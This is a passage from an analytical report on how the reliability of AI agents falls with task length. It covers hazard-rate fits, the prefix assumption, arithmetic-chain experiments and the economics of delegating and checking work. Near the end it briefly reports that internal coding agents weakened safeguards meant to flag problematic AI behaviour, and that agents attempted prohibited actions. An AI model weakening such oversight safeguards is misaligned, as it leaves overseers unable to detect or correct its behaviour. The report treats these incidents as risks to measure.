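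Hamilton (2026) produced the Weibull fits mentioned earlier and found k below 1 for every model, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while agents keep a higher background risk of failure throughout. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

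These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a half-life after all, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The table shows how much this difference in k matters for three imaginary subjects with the same four-hour horizon.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
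|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Success at 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success at 40 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Neither Hamilton nor Ord was sure that the Weibull is the right curve. In Hamilton's comparison, it fitted better than the logistic for seven models and worse for seven. Ord noted that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's, and slightly preferred the Weibull, considering it more plausible in advance. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated k was similar to other agents', since its very long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon should have meant a low, human-like k.

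### How constant hazards can look like a falling one

The curve across tasks can look like a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy. The agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a hard task and a 95% chance of getting through each hour of an easy one. The last column of the table gives the apparent risk of failure in the final hour, calculated by comparing the overall success rate with the rate on tasks one hour shorter.

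| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success | Apparent risk in the final hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 95% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 90% | 58% | 21% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 81% | 44% | 11% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 66% | 33% | 5.5% |
| 16 hours | almost 0 | 44% | 22% | 5.0% |

The apparent risk falls from 27.5% to 5%, although the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works. At one hour, the successes include both kinds of task. At eight hours, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, so the curve reflects only their low hazard. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and sixteen-hour rates has k = 0.56, close to the 0.6 that Ord took as evidence of falling hazards.

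Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 essay. METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty at each length, which flattens the curve, so one would expect a k below 1 even if Ord's original model held for every task. Lapses have a similar effect. If an agent fails 5% of tasks of every length because it misreads the output format, then in a Weibull fit without a lapse rate, those failures will look like a high risk at the start that soon fades.

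### What the slope can rule out

Zhao worked out exactly which within-task hazards are compatible with a given curve. In Zhao's model, the hazard follows the same pattern in every task, but each task multiplies it by its own difficulty. The probability of success on a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^κ)

where Z is the task's difficulty and s sets the scale. The hazard within a task rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. (κ describes a single task here, and k the curve fitted across tasks; Zhao's paper uses the two letters the other way round.) The model assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

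Zhao proves that a logistic curve with slope β can come from any κ of at least β, but not from a smaller one. If β is less than 1, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. If β is 1, it could be constant or rising, and if β is above 1, it must be rising. The same rule holds for a Weibull fit, so a k of 0.6 shows only that κ is at least 0.6.

A success curve can be shallow even when the hazard rises steeply. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every task has a breaking point. The agent never fails before that point and always fails if the task is longer, so the hazard jumps from zero to certainty. If the breaking points vary enough between tasks, the success rate still declines gently with length, at a slope set by their spread.

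The rule is easy to apply to published horizons, because β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.6, so it could have almost any kind of hazard. GPT-5 and o3 had slopes of 1.11 and 1.07 in Zhao's fits to the TH1.0 data, which would imply rising hazards, but these slopes are so close to 1 that sampling error could have pushed them above it.

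### What a second run adds

Running each task more than once provides information that the curve lacks. If the runs are independent for a given task, the chance that two both succeed is the square of the chance for one:

p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^κ)

The chance that two runs both succeed at a task equals the chance that one run succeeds at an equally difficult task 2^(1/κ) times as long. Averaged over all difficulties, the curve for two successes is therefore the single-run curve shifted along the length axis, and the size of the shift gives κ.

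With a constant hazard, κ is 1 and the factor is 2, so two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. In the example with hard and easy tasks, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 25% of the time on hard tasks and 90% on easy ones, for an average of 58%, which matches the single-run success rate at two hours. The hazard is rising on average if two runs at one hour both succeed more often than one run at two hours does, and falling if they both succeed less often.

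The differences can be small. For an agent with β = 0.8 and tasks exactly as long as its 50% horizon, two runs both succeed 33% of the time if κ is 0.8, 36% if the hazard is constant, and 43% if κ is 2. Runs started together could also share a fault in the testing system, which would make them succeed or fail together more often and make the hazard appear to rise.

### Whether a long task starts like a short one

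Neither the slope nor repeated runs show what happens during a run unless the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Without it, comparing one-hour and four-hour tasks doesn't show what happens between the first hour of a run and the fourth.

The hazard could be constant within every run but twice as high, from the first minute, in tasks that are twice as long, perhaps because they involve larger programs. The total risk would then grow with the square of task length, and Zhao's method would give κ = 2. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that agents get worse during a run.

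Results recorded only at the end of a task generally can't reveal this mistake. Whenever success falls with length, an evaluator can draw one survival curve through the success rates at the different lengths, and that curve describes an agent for which the assumption holds. A higher success rate on longer tasks would refute the assumption, but if longer tasks are harder from the start, their success rate is lower, which is consistent with the curve. To test the assumption, an evaluator has to compare how often runs are still correct at the same early point in short and long versions of a task.

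### Four experiments on the prefix assumption

Zhao ran this test with chains of arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other, and it must report every result. A 24-step problem is the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length.

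In the pilot, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48. The other experiments gave the same result, including the one already described with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. That experiment used longer problems because gpt-oss-20b made almost no mistakes on short ones.

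| Experiment | Steps compared | Drop in correct runs (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | first 24 of 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same settings | first 24 of 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | first 24 of 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Search for the cause, Qwen3-8B | first 24 of 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | first 48 of 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

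With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B made hardly any additional mistakes in the first 18 steps. The difference came in steps 19 to 24. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% failed in those steps when the problem was about to end, and 13.4% failed when it continued.

To find the cause of the drop, Zhao gave the models the full 48-entry lists but asked for only the first 24 results. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for the whole drop, though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. On gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half, and much of the rest appeared when Zhao asked for more steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had trouble finding entries in a longer list or lost track during their longer reasoning.

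*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found that models make more mistakes when one prompt contains several tasks, even if they can solve each task reliably alone. The effect appeared in open models and in Claude Opus 5. The paper attributes it to models using fewer tokens on each task when there are several. That explanation doesn't fit Zhao's chains, where Qwen3-8B wrote more tokens per step on the longer problems.

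The 48-step runs also allow a direct check of the hazard within a run, without the prefix assumption. If the hazard were constant for every problem, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would equal the chance that two separate runs both get the first 24 right. In the pilot, the 48-step success rate was 50 percentage points lower than that, so for at least some problems the second half was riskier than the first. Estimates from end results alone exaggerated this rise, giving κ = 7.4 in the pilot, whereas the same method applied within runs gave 3.8.

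Zhao wrote down the design and main analysis of all four experiments before seeing the results, but kept these preregistrations in dated private records instead of a public registry. The experiments cover two small open models and one kind of arithmetic, with no tools, files or chance to test an answer. They show that the prefix assumption can fail, but they don't establish that it fails on METR's tasks. A four-hour programming task might begin much like a one-hour task or with far more code to read, and nobody has measured which is more common.

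### Repeated runs in METR's data

Zhao also applied the method to METR's TH1.0 and TH1.1 results, where most tasks have several runs by each model. Across more than 600 combinations of model and analysis, no 95% interval lay entirely in the range for a falling hazard. This doesn't rule out falling hazards, but the slope, which was the main reason for believing in them, was never evidence for them.

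For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the estimates suggest rising hazards. In the main analysis, the whole interval for κ was above 1 for all five such models in TH1.0 and for nine of ten in TH1.1. For GPT-5 in TH1.0, κ was 3.7, with an interval from 2.1 to 8.5. The rough correlation of two thirds between GPT-5's runs near its horizon, used earlier to plan repeated runs, gives a κ of about 2.3.

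The TH1.1 result is less secure. Opus 4.6 had a κ of 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. Using only pairs of runs that METR started at different times widened the interval to 0.95–3.6, which includes 1, the value for a constant hazard. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten models had an interval entirely above 1. Errors in the time estimates or differences between the timed and untimed tasks could explain this.

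Even the firmer TH1.0 result has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or task difficulty may grow faster than the time people need. Zhao's experiments make the second explanation more credible, because the steps that longer and shorter problems shared were harder in the longer ones. That kind of difference raises κ.

### Watching errors step by step

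Controlled experiments can track the hazard directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure on a long run is a failure to keep carrying out simple steps.

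In this experiment, accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, completed fewer than half its runs by turn 15. If accuracy per step had stayed constant, the number of steps a model could complete half the time would be ln(0.5)/ln(accuracy). That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%, so a gain of half a percentage point on a one-step test would double the horizon.

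To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even with a fully correct record, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding wrong answers to the record lowered accuracy further, so seeing their own past mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones. Larger models were no less susceptible, but the Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A hazard that rises for this reason may be less of a problem in current agents, nearly all of which reason before acting.

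Other step-level studies found that the hazard varies with the kind of step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to recognise repeated records, apply rules to the current record and keep a count, all in the same run. Errors in recognising repeats rose as the run got longer, errors in applying rules stayed about level, and the models lost count only when irrelevant text came before each step. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors by o4-mini and GPT-5.2 in a puzzle about jumping checkers were concentrated on a few hard steps, which differed between the two models. A smooth hazard curve, whether constant, falling or rising, averages over these differences.

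Survival models also assume that the first serious mistake ends the run, but agents can recover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and scientific tasks in which people had marked the first mistake. Of the runs that contained a mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% and never noticed the error in 38.5%. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one, though this may be partly because hard tasks contain more wrong steps throughout. On software tasks, agents often recovered because failed tests and error messages alerted them, while on computer-use tasks they more often noticed the mistake but stayed stuck.

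Recovering from mistakes can change an agent's success curve as much as its error rate does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that makes a mistake on 3% of steps, where each uncorrected mistake has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. If the agent never corrects its mistakes, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting each uncorrected mistake, about 60% survive. Two agents with the same error rate could therefore have very different horizons, and success curves don't show whether one agent does better than another because it makes fewer mistakes or because it corrects more of them.

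### What checkpoint scores would add

A checkpoint score records whether a run is still correct at a fixed point partway through a task. Suppose three agents each complete 66% of eight-hour tasks, and an evaluator checks their work after every two hours' worth of human time. Their results might look like this:

| Point in the task | Agent with constant hazard | Agent with falling hazard | Agent with rising hazard |
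|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 90% | 74% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 69% | 93% |
| 6 hours | 73% | 67% | 83% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 66% | 66% |

All three agents have the same end-of-task score, but they need different improvements. The agent with the falling hazard goes wrong early, perhaps by misunderstanding the task, while the one with the rising hazard starts well and goes wrong later.

A mix of easy and hard tasks could still explain the falling column, because the early failures may all be on hard tasks. The rising column is more informative because mixing tasks of different difficulty can make a constant hazard appear to fall but never to rise. A rise within runs of the same length must therefore be real for at least some tasks. With several runs per task, the evaluator can also apply Zhao's within-run check by comparing how often a run reaches eight hours with how often two runs of the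 same task both reach four.

Many new benchmarks score partial progress, but their scores don't always reveal the hazard. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, has an average of 27 checkpoints per task. It checks them all against the machine's final state so that agents can do the work in any order. The scores therefore show how much an agent achieved but not when it first went wrong. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) also scores subtasks. The 17 models it tested passed an average of 6.4% of tasks, and many runs timed out after making partial progress. A pass-or-fail score would give those runs the same zero as runs that failed at the first command.

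Checkpoints can also be used as starting points for the agent. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose measuring an agent's success on each stage of a task from a correct starting point, multiplying the stage results together, and comparing the product with its success on the whole task. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. A rate near 41% would need no explanation beyond the number of stages, but a rate of only 10% would mean that something about the long run is making the later repairs harder.

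Existing results suggest that the gap can be large. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of successive bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In the benchmark's baseline setting, almost half of the failures on later bugs were on bugs the same agents could fix from correct code. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell back to about the level of a short problem when it was given the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem.

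Restarting an agent removes its earlier mistakes, but it also clears the agent's memory, may reveal what the next stage is, and may put the work in a state the agent would never have reached on its own. The gap between the two scores therefore shows that the long run differs from its parts, but not why. To isolate one cause, the evaluator has to change one thing at a time, for example by correcting the files but keeping the agent's full history.

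An evaluator who wants to test the prefix assumption on realistic work needs tasks that come in two lengths with the same beginning. One version might ask the agent to repair a data-import script, and the other to repair the same script and then build a report from the imported data. The evaluator would run both versions several times and compare how often the script works at the first checkpoint. Zhao's test doesn't strictly need both versions of every task. Zhao split the 100 problems of one experiment into random halves and used each half at only one length. The difference was still significant in all 200 splits, but in another experiment it was significant in only 76% of splits.

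## Using the curve to decide what to delegate

Whether to delegate a task depends on the agent's chance of completing it, the value of success and the harm failure would do.

### How reliable the agent has to be

Let V be the gain from a success, compared with not using the agent, and let L be the loss from a failure that nobody notices until it has done its damage. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating pays when pV − (1 − p)L is greater than zero. The required success rate is therefore

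p* = L/(V + L)

If a completed task saves $100 and an unnoticed failure costs $400, the agent must succeed 80% of the time to break even. A loss of $1,900 raises the requirement to 95%, and a loss of $9,900 raises it to 99%. METR considers some tasks worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, which implies that a failure costs at least 49 times the gain.

At the required success rate, the odds of success equal L/V. On the logistic curve the odds are (h/t)^β, so the longest task worth delegating is

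t* = h (V/L)^(1/β)

The slope, β, determines how quickly the maximum task length worth delegating shrinks as the loss from a failure grows. Doubling that loss divides the length by 1.8 if β = 1.2, but by 3.2 if β = 0.6. This calculation should use the marginal curve, which averages over all tasks of a given length.

### When the agent with the longer horizon is the worse choice

Agent A has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1.2. Agent B has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. A chart of 50% horizons would put B far ahead, but the longest tasks worth delegating are these:

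| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Required success rate | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal to the gain | 50% | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 times the gain | 80% | 38 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 9 times the gain | 90% | 19 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 19 times the gain | 95% | 10 minutes | 3½ minutes |
| 99 times the gain | 99% | 2½ minutes | 14 seconds |

The two curves cross at 30 minutes, where both agents succeed 84% of the time. A is the better choice for any shorter task and B for any longer one, however bad a failure would be. The required success rate determines only whether the better agent is good enough. With a requirement of 80%, somebody who has both agents should give A the tasks under 30 minutes, give B those from 30 to 48 minutes, and keep the rest. With a requirement of 95%, there is no reason to use B. Real agents' slopes usually differ by less than A's and B's do, and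 the differences are hard to establish.

The table assumes that V and L grow in the same proportion as tasks get longer. If they don't, there may be no maximum task length for delegation. Suppose a success is worth $100 for each hour of human work it replaces, but a failure costs $400 however long the task is. Agent B then loses money on tasks shorter than about 85 minutes and makes money on longer ones, because its odds of success fall more slowly than the gain rises. Agent A is worth using only on tasks under 4 minutes. With costs like these, calculating pV − (1 − p)L at each length of interest is safer than looking for a single cutoff.

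### Checking the work

Suppose a person checks each result at a cost of k, and the check misses a share m of the failures. When the check catches a failure, the person does the task without the agent, so only the cost of the check is lost. The required success rate becomes

p* = (mL + k)/(V + mL)

If a success gains $100 and a failure loses $1,900, a $20 check that misses one failure in ten lowers the required success rate from 95% to 72%. With the check, agent A can take tasks of up to 54 minutes and agent B tasks of up to 1 hour 36 minutes. Without it, A can take longer tasks than B, so the choice of agent can depend on whether someone will check the results.

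The success rate an agent needs depends on both the price and the quality of the check. If the check costs $60 instead of $20, the required rate rises from 72% to 86%. Once a check costs as much as a success is worth, no agent is reliable enough to justify it. If the $20 check misses half the failures, the required rate is 92%. If it instead wrongly rejects 10% of correct results, the required rate is 75%.

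Checking a task prevents an expected loss of (1 − p)(1 − m)L, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of failure, 1 − p, is more than k/((1 − m)L), which is 1.2% in this example. If the example's costs apply at every task length, the best policy for agent A is to delegate tasks under 3 minutes without checking them, check those from 3 to 54 minutes, and not delegate longer ones. For agent B, checking becomes worthwhile at 18 seconds.

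In practice, k and m probably rise with task length. METR warns that doubling an agent's horizon does not double the amount of automation. Even if the agent then needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complex and take more human work to fix. A success curve does not include the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the work themselves, which METR says researchers would have to record to turn a horizon into an estimate of time saved.

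### How the slope affects supervision

The steep and shallow agents introduced at the start both have a four-hour horizon but need different supervision. As task length increases from 15 minutes to four hours, the steep agent's failure rate rises fourteenfold, so a supervisor could check a sample of its short tasks and concentrate on the longer ones. The shallow agent's failure rate rises only threefold, so task length is a poor guide to which results need checking, and its supervisor has to check short tasks too.

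On very long tasks, supervision mostly means finding the successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends calculating the cost per success, which is the total spent on attempts, recovery and review, including for failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. Suppose a 16-hour task costs $50 to run and $150 to review. The shallow agent completes 30% of such tasks, for about $660 per success, while the steep agent completes 16%, for about $1,260. If a success is worth $1,000 and the review catches every failure, only the shallow agent is worth using.

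These costs are for attempts at different tasks. Retrying a failed task is less useful, because the agent will probably fail again.

### Why there is no published 99% horizon

A lapse rate of 2% limits success to 98%, so the agent can't complete even the shortest tasks 99% of the time. If a failure does more than 49 times as much harm as a success does good, no task is worth delegating to such an agent without a check. Lapses also shorten the horizons for lower success requirements. Adding a 2% lapse rate while keeping each curve's midpoint and slope the same reduces agent A's 95% horizon from 10 minutes to 7, and agent B's from 3½ minutes to 1½. The 80% horizons fall proportionally less, from 38 minutes to 35 for A and from 48 to 40 for B.

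Faulty tasks have the same effect as lapses, which is why METR wants almost none of them in a suite used to estimate a 99% horizon. Even the 300 diverse tasks it wants in each band of task lengths would leave some uncertainty. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would complete 300 independent tasks without a failure only 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that the agent is better than that. But if the agent failed three of the 300, the 95% interval for its failure rate would run from 0.2% to 2.9%. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set might leave out the kind of task the agent fails in real use.

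METR adds on its page of current results that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long people take. The result would also depend more on the choice of statistical method than a 50% or 80% horizon does.

One can still calculate a 99% horizon from the fitted curve. In 2025, when the best agent had a 50% horizon of about an hour, the research group Epoch AI noted that its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. The odds of success were therefore four times as high on tasks a quarter as long. If that pattern held, odds of 99 to 1 would require tasks about a hundredth as long, or less than a minute. Epoch AI called this a naive extrapolation, but used it to help explain why people had not handed over most hour-long work to AI.

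An error in the slope matters more the further one extrapolates. This can be seen in the two earlier fits to Claude Opus 4.6's results, one with the model's own slope of 0.6 and one with the shared slope of 0.84.

| Success rate | Own slope | Shared slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71 minutes | 96 minutes | 1.3 |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.8 |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 |

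Both fits assume a logistic curve, so the real uncertainty is larger. The two 95% horizons also fall in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where any horizon is unstable.

A reasonable rule is to trust a horizon only if the evaluator has seen about ten failures on independent tasks near that length. This takes about 50 tasks for an 80% horizon, 200 for a 95% horizon and 1,000 for a 99% horizon. Ten failures still give a standard error of about a third of the failure rate. METR's TH1.1 suite, with 228 tasks spread over all lengths, can support an 80% horizon but not a 99% one. Someone who needs 95% reliability on invoices that take 10 minutes would learn more by testing the agent on 200 real invoices than by extrapolating a curve.

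### When the same job has to succeed every time

A company that wants an agent to prepare the same report every week needs to know how often several runs in a row all succeed. The benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the standard estimate for a task with c successes in n runs, which is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With five successes in six runs, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, which is too high on average because it treats a rate estimated from a few runs as exact. The standard estimate assumes that earlier runs don't affect later ones, which would not be true of an agent that edits a shared database.

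In October 2026, Merlet Echavarría fitted pass^4 curves to METR's data. Zhao reports that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by an average factor of 2.33 in TH1.0 and 2.39 in TH1.1. With the TH1.1 factor, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed in all four runs half the time on tasks of about 5 hours.

If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and runs were independent, four runs would have a 50% chance of all succeeding at the length where a single run succeeds 84% of the time. With a slope of 1, that length is 5.3 times shorter than the single-run 50% horizon. If agents always got the same result on the same task, the four-run and single-run horizons would be equal. The measured factors lie between these extremes, so requiring four successes shortens the horizon much less than multiplying the success rates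 would suggest.

This agreement between runs also makes a trial useful. Suppose an agent always completes a third of the tasks of some length, never completes another third, and has an even chance on the rest, roughly as METR found for GPT-5 near its horizon. Before any trial, the chance of success on a task is 50%. After one success, the chance that the next run also succeeds is 83%, and after four successes it is 97%. About 35% of the tasks would pass four trials. A company that needs high reliability could therefore give an agent some recurring jobs whose length equals its 50% horizon, although the curve alone would rule them out. This works only if the job stays the same from week to week. If the data or the instructions change much, it is partly a new task, and the earlier successes are weaker evidence.

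### Splitting a long task into short ones

Since agents do better on short tasks, splitting a long task into pieces might help. The shallow agent, with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, completes 50% of four-hour tasks when it gets them whole and 70% of one-hour tasks. Multiplying the success rates for four one-hour pieces gives 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70, or 24%. With sixteen pieces of 15 minutes, the product is 6%. For the steep agent, the same calculation gives 50% with four pieces and 57% with sixteen. The calculation suggests, without a test of splitting itself, that splitting would greatly reduce the shallow agent's success and slightly improve the steep agent's.

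The multiplication correctly gives the chance of completing four unrelated one-hour tasks drawn at random. But the parts of a single task are related, because a task that is easy for the agent in its first hour is likely to stay easy. In the earlier example with equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, the agent succeeded on an average of 72.5% of one-hour tasks, and the fourth power of that is 28%. It actually succeeded on 44% of four-hour tasks, because nearly all the successes came from easy tasks.

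The pieces are also not a random sample of one-hour tasks. METR chooses tasks that can't be trivially divided into independent parts. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An hour taken from the middle of such a task may be much harder than an ordinary one-hour task if the agent starts without that history. It may also be easier if whoever split the task has already worked out what needs doing.

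Splitting a task can still save work if a person checks each piece before the next begins. Suppose each piece is as hard as an ordinary one-hour task, each check takes ten minutes and catches every failure, and the person redoes any piece that failed. The expected number of failed pieces is the sum of their failure rates, even if the failures are related.

| | Redoing failed work | Checking | Total human time |
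|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, either agent | 2 hours | 10 minutes | 2 h 10 min |
| Four pieces, shallow agent | 1 h 13 min | 40 minutes | 1 h 53 min |
| Four pieces, steep agent | 38 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 h 18 min |

Splitting saves 52 minutes with the steep agent and 17 with the shallow one. The person also has to divide the task and write instructions for each piece, which could easily take more than 17 minutes. Restarting from a verified value restored the model's accuracy in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, but in most real work somebody has to verify the intermediate results.

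Relatedly, Epoch AI argues that an AI that could do every one-second task would not automate the economy, even though all economic work could in principle be split into such tasks. Splitting the work creates more of it, because each piece depends on context from the others and it becomes hard to tell which piece caused a failure. Tasks that are already short can also depend on missing context. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but an agent answering one about a job lacks information about whether its user wants the job and what was said in an earlier conversation.

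### Benchmark horizons and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

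Placing each band at its geometric midpoint, one can draw a logistic curve through the two rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these curves, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Someone who needed 80% reliability would have noticed much less progress than a chart of 50% horizons shows. But each curve is drawn through only two points, which are too few to check its shape, and both 80% horizons are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the bands. Rounding in the October percentages alone could put that month's 80% horizon anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes. OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone.

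Benchmark horizons are far longer. METR's November update gave recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, horizons of about a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with estimates based on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models as of 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the October curve. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

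Part of the difference comes from comparing different models. When Naam uses the benchmark estimate for the same models the companies measured, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These estimates are also indirect, since they convert a general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, into a METR horizon. The two sets of task lengths may also be based on different people's time. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code on the same issues. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to researchers who already know the code, 12 minutes of their time could be one to three and a half hours of a contractor's. This would explain much of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all.

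The rest of the gap may come from the work itself. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and results that a program cannot score. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. If a tenth of the tasks OpenAI's researchers assigned were impossible, the October figures would imply an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the others, instead of 16.

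Success depended more on the kind of work than on which of OpenAI's two length bands a task fell into. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. At the October slope, a task would have to become about 40 times longer for success to fall that much. The two kinds of work may also differ in length, but an organisation that pools them would get a curve that describes neither.

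In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved even where agents automate some components. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI likewise describes people as "still central to AI development". A log of someone's own tasks, with an estimated length and an outcome for each, is better evidence than a benchmark for deciding what to delegate. The log should include randomly chosen tasks, because people tend to give an agent the tasks they already expect it to complete.

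### Failures that do more harm than others

A success curve treats all failures alike, whether the agent leaves a page out of a report or deletes a customer database. The L in the formula for p* therefore has to be the average loss across all the agent's failures. Suppose 98% of failures cost $50 and the other 2% cost $50,000. The average loss is then $1,049, of which the rare failures account for $1,000. If a success is worth $100, the agent must succeed 91% of the time, compared with 33% if every failure cost $50.

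Tests are also most likely to miss rare failures. If this agent fails 5% of its tasks, a severe failure occurs about once in a thousand runs. An evaluator who makes 300 runs has a 74% chance of seeing none, and in that case would probably set the requirement far too low. Evaluators learn more about such failures by testing situations where the agent could delete data or spend money than by adding ordinary tasks.

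Two agents with identical curves can need very different supervision if one stops and reports that it is stuck while the other submits wrong work that looks finished. With a loss 19 times the gain, an agent whose failures all go unnoticed must succeed 95% of the time. If it reported 60% of its failures and never reported a success as a failure, the requirement would fall to 88%. That would raise agent A's maximum task length from 10 to 22 minutes with no change in its success curve.

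An agent can also do harm while completing its task. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in an incident report of 20 October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If side effects cause average harm H per run, whether or not the run succeeds, the required success rate rises to (L + H)/(V + L). When H is larger than V, even an agent that always completes the task is not worth using.

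The risk of side effects probably grows with task length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that a model that persists on long tasks has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs. A curve fitted to the earlier evaluations could not have included these failures, even with more runs.

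*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists what testers should record besides the success rate, including the frequency and severity of errors, how often the agent recovers, and how long it takes to return to a safe state. Testers should also count the prohibited actions the agent attempts and how many of them the surrounding controls block. A blocked attempt to make a forbidden payment does no damage, but it would have with weaker controls. The paper keeps these measures separate and recommends setting a minimum for each before the tests begin, so that a high success rate cannot make up for occasional forbidden payments.
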